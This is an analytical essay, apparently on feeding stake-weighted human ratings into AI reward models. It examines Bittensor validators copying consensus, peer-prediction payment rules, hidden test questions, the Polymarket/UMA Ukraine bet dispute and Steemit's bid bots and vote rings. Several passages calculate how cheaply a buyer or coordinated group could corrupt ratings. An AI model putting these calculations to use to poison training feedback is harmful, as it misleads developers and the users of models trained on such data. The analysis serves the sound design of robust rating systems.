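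In an undated blog post, Numerai claims that participants who stake tend to have better models. That is plausible, because they can test a model without staking, see its scores and then decide whether to risk money on it. But the post describes choosing 200 staked models and then keeping the 100 that worked best together, so Numerai did not rely on stake alone. A fair test would compare the Meta Model with an equal-weight average of the same staked predictions.

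### Why preference ratings are different

If one rater prefers a short, blunt answer and another a longer, gentler one, perhaps neither is wrong. Unlike with a prediction about a stock price, no later event will show who was right, so there is no p to put into the log-odds formula and no way to settle a bet.

A platform could instead settle bets by majority vote, but stake would then move towards people who are good at predicting the majority. If votes are weighted by stake, someone who holds 60% of it can never lose. For example, if everyone on the losing side gives up 10% of their stake to the winning side, the 60% holder's share grows whenever others disagree with them, whatever the quality of the answers. Bittensor's rewards for agreeing with most of the stake carry a milder form of this risk.

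Differences in taste also create a problem that more raters won't solve. Suppose 60% of a model's users prefer short answers, but people who prefer long ones hold most of the stake. A large stake-weighted pool will precisely measure preferences weighted by stake, and the reward model will learn to favour long answers. In an equally weighted random sample of users, the share preferring short answers would get closer to 60% as the sample grew.

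Some ratings can be checked against a later outcome. A user can report whether a suggested repair worked, and a forecast written by a model can turn out true or false. If the platform can wait for the result, it could let raters bet on the outcome and weight their ratings by their winnings.

### Stake as a sign of how much people care

Besides improving accuracy, unequal weights can reflect how much raters care, whereas equal votes treat a slight preference the same as a strong one. Suppose 60 people slightly prefer answer A for its tone, and 40 people strongly prefer B because their screen readers can't read A's layout. If each of the 60 would pay $1 to get their way and each of the 40 would pay $5, then weighting votes by those amounts makes B win, $200 to $60. A designer could reasonably prefer that result.

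But what people will pay also depends on how much they have. A student with $10,000 and an investor with $1 million might care equally about a rating, and each be willing to give up 0.01% of their wealth to get their way. The student would then offer $1 and the investor $100. Even if the student cared ten times as much, they would offer only $10. Money is a fair measure of how strongly people feel only when they are about equally rich, and crypto holdings are usually very unequal.

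Stake is a worse measure than payment of how much raters care about an answer, because stakers expect their deposit back. They may have locked it up to earn rewards, with no strong view about any answer. The same deposit also backs their votes on hundreds of comparisons, so its size can't show which ones they care about.

How someone divides their voting power is more informative. In Kiayias and colleagues' description of Steemit, a full-strength vote uses up about 2% of a voter's power, which recovers over several days, so voters have to save it for posts they like. But Steemit then multiplies each vote by the voter's tokens, so wealthier voters have more influence. A rating scheme could instead give every rater, regardless of wealth, 100 points a week to spread over comparisons as they like. The 40 screen-reader users could then put many of their points on one comparison.

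### Weights that raters earn

A designer who wants accurate ratings can measure each rater's accuracy directly by mixing in test questions with known answers. A small study suggests that raters can differ widely. In *Governance Challenges in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Alsagheer, Kamal and colleagues (2025) gave ten people a reasoning test, then asked them to judge whether GPT-4's answers to similar questions were correct. Those who did well on the test disagreed with an expert's labels 8% of the time, and the others 34% of the time. With these error rates, the log-odds rule would give each of the better raters about 3.7 times as much weight. The exact figures are unreliable because the study had only ten participants and one expert, and its questions had right answers, which many preference ratings don't.

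Short tests are unreliable. Among raters who are right 70% of the time, about 15% will get at least nine of ten test questions right, and about 15% will get five or fewer. The log-odds rule makes this worse, because a perfect score produces an infinite weight. For small tests, Berend and Kontorovich analyse a safer weight, which is the share of correct answers minus one half. A score of nine out of ten then gives a weight of 0.4, and a perfect score gives 0.5. But this rule can't take full advantage of one outstanding rater.

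*On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) concludes that weights with upper and lower limits can make majority voting work for almost any mix of incompetent voters, even if the weights follow competence only approximately, with random error. Stake might qualify as such a weight if it followed competence even loosely, but a designer would need test questions to check this, and those questions would supply better weights.

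Giving accurate raters more weight also seems safer than dropping everyone else. *wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*, a forum post using data from the forecasting site Metaculus, compares the whole crowd with groups of the 5 to 30 forecasters with the best records. The small groups almost always did worse on average. Even good forecasters make errors that a larger crowd would average out.

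Where test questions are scarce, a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 estimates accuracy from the ratings alone. It first treats the majority answer to each question as correct and calculates how often each rater agrees with it. It then gives the more reliable raters more weight, recalculates the answers, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing. This works well when most raters are better than chance and make independent errors. But if six out of ten raters copy one another, the method may score those six as the accurate ones. On questions of taste, it can score raters with a minority preference as if they were careless.

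Driss and colleagues' tuned weights don't depend on the majority, but someone still has to supply the trusted data used to tune them. If that data consists of preferences, the model learns the tastes of the people chosen to supply it. For preference comparisons, a sensible starting point is to recruit a sample of raters that resembles the model's users, weight them equally, and use test questions only to catch raters who aren't paying attention.

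A scheme can also require deposits without using them as weights. Every rater could deposit the same amount and lose part of it for failing test questions with clear answers. Raters would then have a reason to be careful, as supporters of staking want, and a richer rater could gain extra weight only by opening more accounts.

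## Paying raters when there is no answer key

Deposits make raters careful only if the designer can tell which ratings deserve a penalty, and most preference ratings have no correct answer to check against. The designer can pay a flat fee, reward agreement with the majority, compare raters in a subtler way called peer prediction, mix in hidden test questions, or take away raters' stake. This choice also determines how much a rater loses by selling a rating, and a buyer must offer at least roughly that much.

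### Flat fees and pay for agreement

A flat fee gives raters no reason to refuse a bribe, though many would refuse anyway. A rater who earns $1 for choosing either answer loses nothing by accepting ten cents to choose B, unless someone finds out.

Paying raters to agree with each other makes them more expensive to bribe. Suppose raters choose between responses A and B, and the platform pays a rater $1 for matching another rater picked at random. If 80% of the others choose A, a rater expects to earn 80 cents for choosing A and 20 cents for choosing B, so a bribe to switch to B has to exceed 60 cents. If only 60% choose A, the bribe has to exceed just 20 cents. The protection is therefore weakest when raters are almost evenly split, which is also when a buyer needs to bribe the fewest raters to change the majority.

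The same payment gives raters in the minority a reason to hide their opinions, as in the earlier 60-to-40 example. Suppose 80% of raters prefer longer answers. A rater who prefers the shorter answer in a pair takes that preference as a hint that others might share it, but still expects 60% of them to choose the longer one, and so expects to earn 20 cents more by choosing it too. If everyone in the minority reasons this way, the platform records a unanimous vote. A reward model fitted to the honest 80-to-20 split would score the longer answer 1.4 points higher, but if it were fitted to a unanimous vote, that lead could grow without limit.

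*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) explains that paying raters for agreement requires a strong condition. Whatever opinion a rater forms, they must believe that others are more likely to report the same one than any other opinion.

### How Bittensor's validators came to copy one another

Because Bittensor's scoring rule, Yuma Consensus, rewards agreement, a validator can earn well by simply submitting the stake-weighted median. Suppose three honest validators and one copier each hold a quarter of the stake, and the honest ones differ slightly about miners A and B:

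| | Scores for A and B | After clipping | Share of validators' pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validator 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.4 | 24% |
| Validator 2 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 26% |
| Validator 3 | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.6 and 0.3 | 24% |
| Copier | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 26% |

The copier earns as much as the luckiest honest validator and more than the other two, without paying to test anything. As in the earlier example, this assumes the full bonds penalty and steady scores. Opentensor's *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), a working paper from the foundation behind the network, proves more generally that a validator maximises its earnings in a single round by reporting the consensus, if miners' pay stays fixed and the full bonds penalty applies. According to Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem*, a guide last updated in August 2026, many large copiers reported the consensus and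 earned more per staked token than honest validators.

Copying also makes bribery cheaper. If copiers hold 60% of the stake and follow the median of the other 40%, a buyer has to bribe only validators who hold a little over 20% of the total stake.

Opentensor's remedy is a commit-reveal procedure, which hides each validator's scores until it is too late to copy them:

1. Before a first deadline, each validator combines their scores with a random number and publishes a hash of the two. A hash is a short code that anyone can compute from the data but nobody can practically turn back into the data.
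2. Before a second deadline, the validator publishes the scores and the random number.
3. The network computes the hash again. If it matches, the scores count. If it doesn't, the network keeps the validator's scores from the previous round.

Without the random number, identical scores would produce the same hash, and a copier could recognise scores that had appeared before. Bittensor now encrypts the scores so that they unlock automatically after a set time.

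A copier can still submit old scores. To estimate how much it would earn by doing so, Opentensor took about two days of records from 30 subnets in May 2024 and added an imaginary copier with 5% of the stake in each. In 20 subnets, a long enough delay pushed the copier's earnings per token below those of the median validator. The shortest delay that worked ranged from 1.2 hours to almost 23 hours. In the other 10, no delay that Opentensor tried was long enough.

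Even in those 20 subnets, the copier had little reason to stop. A validator who gives up can delegate the stake to someone else, who by default keeps 18% of the earnings. Delegating would therefore pay better only if the copier earned less than 82% of what the median validator earns, which didn't happen in any of the 30 subnets. In five subnets where concealment worked well, the copier still earned about 95%.

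The paper's proof that copying loses to honest work covers one round and relies on favourable assumptions: all honest validators see the same thing, what they see changes unpredictably from round to round, and testing takes little effort. These assumptions fit work whose quality later becomes known, such as weather forecasts. For images or text summaries, honest validators may never agree on a score, so the proof doesn't apply, and Opentensor proposes peer prediction instead. The paper leaves open whether copying also loses over many rounds.

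Opentensor's *Amplifying the Weight-copying Penalty in Bittensor* (2024) tested adjusting how quickly validators' bonds respond to new scores. On historical data, this shortened the necessary delay in eight subnets, including two where it fell from 15 rounds to 7. It didn't help everywhere, and in one simulation it began to favour the copier after eight rounds. The 2026 guide gives no figures for how common copying is now. It warns that "nothing can prevent weight copying" if the ranking of miners barely changes during the delay, but it suggests a newer version of the bond adjustment for subnets where rankings change slowly.

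Sealing works better for preference ratings in one respect: each pair of answers is new, so a rater has no old scores to copy. But raters can still guess what most people will choose, and friends can tell each other what they picked.

### Peer prediction

Peer prediction also compares raters with one another, but it accounts for how common each opinion is. In a version Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser published in 2005, the platform turns each rater's report into a forecast of what another rater will say and pays the first rater based on its accuracy.

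*Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (Han, Tao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 raters each judge an answer good or poor. Beforehand, everyone thinks any given rater has a two-thirds chance of finding it good. A rater who finds it good then expects 80% of the others to agree, while one who finds it poor expects 60% to agree. The platform has to know these percentages too.

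The payment uses the Brier rule, a standard way to score forecasts. If the forecast gave a probability q to what the other rater actually said, the score is 2q minus the sum of the squares of the two forecast probabilities. A report of "good" counts as an 80% forecast of "good", so if the other rater also says "good", the score is 2 × 0.8 − (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.92. The full set of scores is:

| | Other rater says good | Other rater says poor |
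|---|---|---|
| Report good | 0.92 | −0.28 |
| Report poor | 0.28 | 0.68 |

A rater who finds the answer poor expects to earn 0.4 × 0.28 + 0.6 × 0.68 = 0.52 for saying so and 0.20 for saying "good". A rater who finds it good expects to earn 0.68 for an honest report and 0.36 for a false one. Honesty is therefore each rater's best choice as long as the others are honest, which makes it an equilibrium. Honest raters earn 0.63 on average.

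The rule also gives a rater who prefers shorter answers a reason to report honestly. If raters who prefer longer answers expect 85% of others to agree with them, a rater in the minority expects to earn 0.52 for reporting honestly and 0.40 for following the majority.

Honesty isn't the only equilibrium. If everyone says "good" without reading the answer, each rater earns 0.92, while a lone rater who says "poor" earns 0.28. If everyone says "poor", each earns 0.68. Both outcomes pay better than honesty and take less effort. Kong, Ligett and Schoenebeck's *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) adds a penalty when everyone gives the same report. That makes honesty more attractive to the pool as a whole, but it doesn't address a smaller group that coordinates its reports.

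Suppose 40 of the 100 raters agree beforehand to say "good" every time, while the other 60 stay honest. A member of the group earns 0.92 when compared with another member and 0.52 on average when compared with an outsider. This averages about 0.68, more than the 0.63 for honesty. By Han and colleagues' formula, 28 members are enough to earn more than they would by being honest. A group whose members refuse to lose money even when they personally find the answer poor needs 45. Switching to the logarithmic scoring rule, also common, raises the first threshold only from 28 to 29.

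A buyer could exploit this. If one unit of score is worth $1 and everyone else is honest, a rater who finds the answer poor gives up 32 cents by calling it good. The designer could make a $1 bribe unprofitable to accept by more than tripling every payment, which would raise the average cost of an honest rating to about $2. But if the rater expects more than a third of the others to say "good" regardless of their opinion, saying "good" pays more even without a bribe. A buyer could encourage this belief by promising to compensate anyone who says "good" and ends up in the minority. If most raters then say "good", the buyer owes nothing.

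### Recent designs for preference raters

The 2005 method requires the platform to know what raters believe about one another. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, avoid this by using a third answer. Suppose a rater says that A beats B. The platform finds one person who compared the third answer, C, with B and another who compared C with A. If A really is better than B, C should be more likely to beat B than to beat A. The rater therefore gains a point if C beat B and loses one if it didn't. The scoring is reversed for the comparison between C and A.

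If 70% of people choose C over B and 30% choose C over A, a rater expects 0.8 points for saying that A beats B and −0.8 for saying the opposite. If everyone simply reports that the first answer listed wins, the bonus and the penalty cancel and nobody earns anything. Chen, Feng and Yu prove that no equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy pays more than honesty, although one in which everyone reverses their answers pays the same. The platform may need up to six times as many different pairs, because each payment requires suitable comparisons with a third answer.

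In the 2026 design by Chen and colleagues, raters rank several answers. Two raters each gain a point for every pair of answers they put in the same order and lose a point for every pair they order differently. If one ranks three answers A, B, C and the other ranks them B, A, C, they agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so each earns one point. This design still pays raters for agreeing, but it avoids the earlier problem by assuming that they know nothing in advance about which answer others will prefer. Under that assumption, a rater's own preference is the best available guide to everyone else's.

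Under this assumption, an honest ranking raises the average payment and never lowers the chance of reaching any particular total. That matters if, for example, the platform rehires only raters who score above some minimum. Chen and colleagues also tested the rule on people's real rankings of ten kinds of sushi. A rater's average payment fell as they scrambled the rater's ranking, but honest reporting didn't give a better chance of reaching every level of pay.

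Raters could still earn the maximum by all submitting one fixed ranking, such as the order in which the answers appear. The platform can prevent this by shuffling the answers for each rater and rewording them. Shuffling doesn't help when raters can rank answers by something easy to see that has little to do with quality. Chen and colleagues give the example of people who rank academic work by the authors' institutions. With AI answers, raters could rank by length.

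Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown's *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) proves that when careful judgment takes effort, any payment rule based only on raters' reports leaves some case in which everyone does better by reporting a low-quality signal.

A related rule trains AI models instead of paying people. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), an answer's reward rises with how much it helps predict the other participants' answers. An uninformative answer gets no reward, and no equilibrium gives a higher reward than the honest one. But this result compares only equilibria, so it doesn't show that a coordinated group would fail.

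Manyika and colleagues model raters who choose both how much effort to make and whether to tell the truth. They set three requirements for a good payment scheme:

- **Uninformed equilibrium incompatibility.** Judging by the name, raters shouldn't be able to settle into an equilibrium where they answer without looking.
- **ω-Bayes-Nash incentive compatibility.** This is presumably a version of the condition that honesty should be each rater's best choice when the others are honest, with ω setting how strictly it applies.
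- **Effort competitiveness.** Careful work should apparently pay at least as well as careless work.

Their abstract names these properties without defining them. Acyclic Peer Agreement, their still unproven scheme, is meant to meet all three.

None of these designs for human raters accounts for outside bribes. Chen, Feng and Yu assume that raters want only to maximise their expected payment from the platform. The 2026 design covers raters with different attitudes to risk, but the platform's payment is still the only money in the model. Manyika and colleagues don't mention bribes in their abstract. A proof that honesty is the best choice therefore fails once a bribe exceeds the rater's loss from lying. In the example with A, B and C, that loss is 1.6 points, so if a point is worth ten cents, a buyer needs to offer just over 16 cents.

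The designs also work poorly for raters who know their tastes are unusual. Someone who prefers short answers but has learned that most people like longer ones can't use their own preference to predict what others will say. Such raters may earn more by imitating the majority, and they are often the people whose ratings a developer most needs.

### Hidden test questions

Fines for failing hidden test questions deter bribery only if they are large enough. Suppose a buyer offers a bribe b for each bought rating, and a share p of the items are tests that raters can't recognise. A rater who sells every verdict collects the bribe on the ordinary items and pays a penalty F on the tests. Selling loses money on average if

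p × F > (1 − p) × b, or F > b(1 − p)/p

If 5% of items are tests, the penalty must exceed $0.95/0.05 = $19 to deter a rater from taking a $1 bribe. With 1% tests it must exceed $99, and with 20% tests only $4. Opentensor suggests occasional tests with penalties of roughly this size to deter collusion on Bittensor, but leaves the details to future work.

This calculation assumes that bribed raters fail every test and honest raters pass them all. If the bribed verdict is correct on half of the tests, bribed raters fail half as often, and the penalty must exceed $38. If honest raters also fail 10% of the tests by mistake, taking the bribe raises a rater's failure rate by only 40 percentage points, and the penalty must exceed $47.50. When 5% of items are tests, those mistakes would cost an honest rater about 24 cents per item on average, which the platform would have to make up in higher pay.

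No penalty works if raters can recognise the tests. A software company's agent might bribe raters only on comparisons of accounting software. If the tests are sums and history questions, a bribed rater can answer them all correctly and still sell every verdict the company wants. The platform would have to include accounting questions where the answer that favours the company's product is clearly worse. It would also need to replace the tests regularly, because raters could share the ones they spot.

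Tests also fail when honest raters disagree. If the platform treats A as correct on a pair that splits them 60 to 40, it will fine 40% of honest raters. Raters will soon learn to report the answer they expect the platform to mark correct, rather than their own.

*Users as Annotators* (2025) describes a way to check raters without an answer key. The platform shows users answers from two AI models, one of which is known to be better overall. Users who regularly prefer the stronger model's answers are probably paying attention, so their ratings count for more. This can identify people who click at random, but it takes many comparisons because the weaker model sometimes gives the better answer. A rater bribed to favour one product could also pass easily, because most comparisons would not involve that product.

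### Loss of stake and the Polymarket dispute

A fine works only if the platform can collect it. A rater with no deposit and no unpaid wages can leave without paying, so the platform has to hold the money in advance. A stake works well as this deposit, but when stake also determines a rater's influence, penalties must grow with that influence. If a large holder can sell one verdict for $1,000 and 5% of the items are tests, the penalty for each failed test must exceed $19,000 to deter the sale.

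Without test questions, a platform could take stake from everyone who votes against the majority. This creates the same incentive as paying raters for agreement, but with larger sums. It discourages a lone rater from taking a bribe, but if a buyer bribes the majority, the honest minority loses its stake.

UMA, a service whose token holders vote on disputed facts, shows how a token vote can produce a contested answer. The betting site Polymarket uses UMA to settle bets. Someone proposes an outcome, which becomes final if nobody challenges it within a set period (UMA, *Improving Oracle Efficiency with Managed Proposers*, 2025). If someone challenges it, UMA's stakers vote.

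In March 2025, Polymarket users had bet about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with US President Donald Trump before April. The bet settled as "yes" even though there was no agreement. According to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*, a large UMA holder cast many "yes" votes after a challenge. In Digital Money Box's *Polymarket faces scrutiny over $7M Ukraine mineral deal bet*, a crypto security researcher known as Vladimir S. alleges that this person used three accounts to cast 5 million tokens, 25% of all votes, and profited from the false result.

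Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its users' expectations and its own clarification that "yes" was premature. But it refused to refund anyone, saying "this wasn't a market failure". The quarter of the votes allegedly cast by the large holder can't make a majority, so other token holders must have voted "yes" too. They may have followed that holder, read the question differently or missed the clarification. In May 2025, UMA began showing Polymarket's clarifications inside its voting app so that all voters would have the same information.

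On 6 August 2025, UMA's token holders approved a larger change, a new contract for Polymarket's bets that Poettcker (2025) had proposed in *UMIP-189*. The contract lets only approved people propose outcomes (The Block, *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties*). Wrong proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68% in the first month, according to UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025). This is a before-and-after comparison, and the mix of bets may also have changed. More importantly, UMA's stakers still decide the remaining disputes, so the new contract reduced the number of contested votes but did not make those votes harder to buy.

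Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, describes a later dispute, in June 2026, over whether an interim agreement counted as the "permanent" peace that the bet required. In July, Vigna (2026), in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*, reported on a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's process for settling bets can be manipulated. In the Ukraine case, outsiders could at least compare the vote with the news, but they have no such check on a vote about which of two answers is better.

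## Steemit, where votes on content were sold

Steemit, a blogging site that opened in 2016, is the closest precedent for a market in stake-weighted ratings. Its readers voted on writing, which has no answer key, and each vote counted in proportion to the tokens the voter had locked up. Both authors and voters earned money from the votes. Steemit kept its records on a public blockchain, so researchers could later compare who had paid whom with who had voted for what.

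### How votes became money

Steemit users gave their votes weight by locking up a token called STEEM in exchange for an equal number of units of Steem Power. They could get the tokens back in 13 equal weekly instalments. They could also lend their Steem Power to another account while they kept ownership of the tokens, which later made it easy to rent out votes.

The rewards came from newly created STEEM, so readers paid nothing to vote. Li and Palanisamy (2019), in *Incentivized Blockchain-based Social Media Platforms*, put the reward pool at about 53,800 STEEM a day in August 2018, or roughly $134,500 at the exchange rate they used. Each post's share of the pool depended on the weighted votes it received in its first seven days. The author got 75% of the post's reward, and the voters shared the other 25% as a curation reward.

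Li and Palanisamy took the rule for dividing the voters' share from the site's source code. If a post's total reward is R, each voter receives

0.25 × R × (√(b + v) − √b)/√T × min(t/30, 1)

Here v is the weight of the voter's vote, b is the weight of all earlier votes on the post, T is the post's final total, and t is the number of minutes since the post appeared. The square roots favour people who vote before others do. The last factor discourages voting too early, because a vote in the first half hour earns only part of its reward and the post's author gets the rest.

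Suppose a post earns 100 STEEM and four people with equal stakes vote for it:

| | Minutes after posting | Reward before the early-vote penalty | Reward received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 6 | 12.5 STEEM | 2.5 STEEM |
| Voter 2 | 30 | 5.2 STEEM | 5.2 STEEM |
| Voter 3 | 60 | 4.0 STEEM | 4.0 STEEM |
| Voter 4 | 600 | 3.3 STEEM | 3.3 STEEM |

The author receives 75 STEEM plus the 10 that Voter 1 forfeits. If Voter 1 had waited until just before Voter 2 voted, they would have kept almost all of the 12.5 STEEM. Voters therefore earned the most by choosing posts they expected the crowd to like, whether or not they liked the posts themselves, and voting about half an hour after each one appeared, before the crowd arrived.

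Many users timed their votes accordingly. Li and Palanisamy examined 539 million operations, such as posts, votes and payments, by 1.12 million users between March 2016 and August 2018. The total weight of votes peaked 6 seconds after posting and again at 1,803 seconds. The network recorded a new block of data every three seconds, so 1,803 seconds was the first opportunity to vote after the half-hour penalty ended. The smallest holders largely ignored timing, while all other holders contributed more to both peaks.

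Six seconds is too short to read a post, so these voters were probably using programs. They also gave up more than 99% of the curation reward on these votes. Li and Palanisamy think many users were still following a strategy of voting early. Some may instead have been voting for their own posts, since the forfeited reward would then come back to them as authors.

### Selling votes by auction

A user with enough Steem Power could direct 100 STEEM from the pool to any post. The post's author would receive 75 STEEM, and so would profit from buying the vote for anything less. The seller could also keep the curation reward. Each purchased vote left less of the pool for other authors.

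Sellers had a limited supply of votes because voting power recovered by 20 percentage points a day, enough for about ten full-strength votes at 2% each. *Financial Incentives in Crowdsourced Content Curation* (Mosteiro, 2018) describes how accounts called bid bots auctioned these votes automatically. Authors sent tokens to a bot, and when its voting power was full again, it divided one full-strength vote among them in proportion to their bids.

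If the bot's vote is worth 100 STEEM and three authors bid 30, 20 and 10 STEEM, the highest bidder gets half of the vote. Their post earns 50 STEEM and they keep 37.5, a profit of 7.5 STEEM. If a fourth author then bids 30, each 30-STEEM bid buys only a third of the vote and returns 25 STEEM. The bidders as a group break even when their bids total 75 STEEM. Some may have accepted a loss because votes also moved a post towards the front page.

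According to Mosteiro, bid bots were by far the most common type of bot on Steemit, and buyers could compare them on a separate website. Eight of the ten accounts that earned the most curation rewards in July 2018 were voting bots.

### Counting the sales

Li and Palanisamy looked for payments whose attached message contained only a link to a recent post by the sender. They counted such a payment as a suspected vote sale if the recipient then voted for the post within seven days of its publication. Of the 18.2 million payments in their data, 5.03 million carried such a link, and 2.94 million, or 16.17% of all payments, were also followed by the vote. One account made 113,068 of these trades and earned nearly $1 million, a little under $9 per trade.

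The method probably undercounts sales overall. It misses those in which the buyer paid in another currency, used a different account from the author's or added other words to the message. It also misses subscriptions that covered many posts, and sellers who took payment through one account and voted with another. Some of the 2.1 million payments that carried a link but led to no matching vote may be missed sales, while others may be unsuccessful bids. A few suspected sales may be innocent, such as when someone sent a friend a tip with a link and the friend voted for the post because they liked it.

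The 16.17% is a share of payments, so it doesn't show what fraction of votes was bought. In *24 hrs analysis of Bid-Bot usage in Steemit* (2018), a Steemit user called FireDream estimated the bots' share of the reward pool on one day in May 2018. That day, 19 bots directed 11,302 STEEM to 2,225 posts, about 23% of what the pool received. Half of the 11,302 STEEM went to 163 posts.

At the time, a post's reward was proportional to the weight of its votes. If a developer had used that day's votes as preference ratings, nearly a quarter of the votes' weight would have come from bots that sold votes. This estimate covers only one day and assumes the bots sold every vote they cast, but it leaves out private deals and smaller bots.

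### Why large holders rented out their stake

Some large holders on Steemit lent their stake to the bots, although supporters of stake weighting expect large holders to protect a platform because they own so much of it. Li and Palanisamy traced loans of Steem Power to the 30 highest-earning suspected bots and found that most regularly paid rent to lenders. One lender earned more than $1.5 million. They report that this user was also behind the leading "witness", one of the 21 elected accounts that ran the network.

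Renting can pay even when it damages the platform, because the lender keeps all the rent but bears only part of the damage. Suppose someone with 5% of all tokens earns $1.5 million in rent, and the sale of votes reduces the total value of the tokens by $10 million. The lender loses $500,000 on their own tokens and is still $1 million better off. The 13-week withdrawal period exposes them to a falling price, but renting still pays unless their share of the loss exceeds the rent.

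Renting also meant that the person with money at risk did not choose which posts to vote for. A bot chose them according to the bids.

Reppo also pays publishers and voters out of newly created tokens. If publishers' rewards grow with votes, publishers have the same reason to buy votes that Steemit authors had, unless the publication fee exceeds the gain or the datanet's owner admits only voters who refuse to sell.

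### Voting for oneself and for friends

A holder could also publish a worthless post and vote for it, collecting both the author's 75% and the voters' 25%. This was four times what an average vote for someone else's post earned. Mosteiro estimated the profit using data from July 2018. A user with 10,000 units of Steem Power would have received about 0.64 STEEM for each full vote and could cast ten a day. If the user reinvested all earnings, the stake would have grown by about 26% in a year. Mosteiro's table gives 19%, which doesn't match the inputs. The gain is in tokens, so a fall in the price of STEEM could cancel it.

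In a voting ring, people vote for one another's posts. Two holders with equal stakes who exchange votes earn as much as they would by voting for themselves, but the votes look more like ordinary support. One person can also create a ring by splitting their stake among several accounts. This sybil attack adds no voting weight, but it hides the self-voting. Some Steemit users proposed making repeated votes for the same account count for less. A large enough ring could avoid this penalty by rotating its votes.

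Kiayias and colleagues proved that unequal stakes can put the wrong post on top even when everyone is honest. They also simulated collusion, using 100 honest voters, equal stakes and 100 posts, including one that nobody liked and that started at the bottom of the list. Between 1 and 100 colluders voted only for that post. It gained no places when there were few colluders, but suddenly rose to the top when there were about half as many colluders as honest voters.

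Each honest voter's liking for an ordinary post was a random number between 0 and 1, and the strength of the vote equaled that number, so an ordinary post collected about 50 points. Each colluder gave the worthless post a full point, so 50 colluders matched that total. The jump occurred because most ordinary posts were within six points of 50, and the worthless post overtook them nearly all at once.

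The 50 colluders were a third of the 150 voters. If votes were weighted by stake, a single holder with a third of the stake could presumably do the same alone. The honest voters in the simulation also had time to vote on every post. On a busy site, most posts get little attention, so a much smaller group of colluders can push one up the list.

Kiayias and colleagues also used a measure that counts how many posts, from the top down, are in exactly the right order. By that measure, they found that even a single colluder almost ruined the ranking. But the measure is very strict, because swapping the second and third posts stops the count at one even if the rest of the list is perfect.

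### What the rewards favoured

Unbought votes did not necessarily reward useful writing either. Thelwall (2017), in *Can Social News Websites Pay for Content and Curation?*, analysed 58,054 first posts in English and 925,092 later ones, written up to July 2017. About 82% of the first posts and 78% of the later ones earned nothing, so even a small bought vote could lift a post above most others.

The highest reward for a first post was $20,681, for an article about promoting Steemit in South Africa. Among later posts, the record was $44,529 for an article about a new graphical interface for the site. More generally, first posts did better when they were personal and mentioned Steemit:

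| | Posts earning at least 10 cents | Posts earning less |
|---|---|---|
| Contained "SteemIt" | 44% | 20% |
| Contained "my" | 74% | 50% |
| Contained "friend" | 27% | 15% |

A typical first post earned 1.2 cents, while a typical first post that asked readers to "follow me" earned 3.0 cents. Diet advice, sports news and election reports tended to earn little. After August 2016, a first post's length had almost no relation to its reward. Later posts also earned more when they contained personal words or mentioned the site.

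Thelwall concludes that making connections seems to have mattered more than providing information. This is plausible because a new friend might vote for the voter's own posts in return. However, Thelwall did not measure the quality of the posts or separate bought votes from sincere ones, and readers may have enjoyed friendly introductions. The motive may not matter much for training AI models, because a reward model fitted to these votes could learn to give higher scores to chatty answers that praise the platform, whether or not they help the user.

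Li and Palanisamy found that authors with more followers, more posts and more stake tended to earn more. These correlations alone can't show whether good authors attracted readers and kept their earnings on the site, or whether authors used their stake to vote for themselves.

### The repair of August 2019

In 2019, the company behind Steemit announced new rules meant to reduce the influence of bots and make self-voting less attractive (Steemit, 2019). *The Reduced Author Rewards of The Economic Improvement Proposal*, a post by a critic of the reform, quotes a supporter who argued for it on the grounds that "bid bots pretty much rule the platform".

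The rules changed on 27 August 2019, in an update called Hardfork 21. Steemit's notice to users, *Hardfork 21 is HAPPENING. What will change?*, describes three main changes to rewards:

- **An equal split.** Authors and voters would each receive 50% of a post's reward, instead of 75% and 25%.
- **A new reward curve.** Posts that would have earned less than 20 STEEM would now earn less than before, and posts above that level would earn more.
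- **Separate downvotes.** A downvote reduces a post's reward. Users now got some downvotes that did not use up their ordinary voting power.

The equal split made buying votes less profitable. In the auction of a 100-STEEM vote, bidders would now break even at a total of 50 STEEM instead of 75. Voting for oneself would earn twice as much as an average vote for someone else, instead of four times as much. Buying votes and voting for oneself were still worth doing, but honest voting now earned more than it had before.

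*The Economic Theory of HF21's EIP* explains that the new curve targeted users who gave themselves many small rewards without anyone noticing. Before June 2017, Steemit had used an even steeper curve, under which a post with twice the votes earned four times as much, according to *reward curve deep dive*. It then made rewards proportional to votes. A curve that favours popular posts makes small self-votes less profitable but does little to stop a large holder whose single vote is worth more than 20 STEEM.

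Users had always been able to downvote, but Mosteiro points out that doing so meant giving up the chance of a curation reward. Policing the site therefore depended on people willing to give up money. The separate allowance let users downvote without giving up that chance.

*Impact of downvotes on bot and user engagement* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) studied the results using regression discontinuity in time, which compares activity shortly before and after a date and treats a sudden change as the effect of whatever happened then. Votes by bots and payments from users to bots fell significantly, but the amount of voting power users lent to bots did not change significantly. Human users also cast fewer votes, the total number of posts and comments dropped, and more users downvoted people who had downvoted them.

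The lending continued, so the owners apparently did not take back control of their votes. The bots may have switched from selling votes to voting for posts likely to become popular, which could now earn a bot half of a post's reward. That would be less corrupt than selling votes, but it would mean that making vote selling less profitable had not brought back human judgment.

### Which change made the difference

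Li and colleagues attribute the decline in bot activity to the separate downvotes, but several other changes made the same day could also have caused it, and their method can't separate the effects. Smartsteem, a service affected by the update, warned in *The Future* (2019) that the equal split and a new development fund would reduce its income. *A serious attempt at repairing the STEEM Economic Improvement Proposal* applied the new split and curve to recent transactions and found that these two rules alone would make bid bots less profitable to use.

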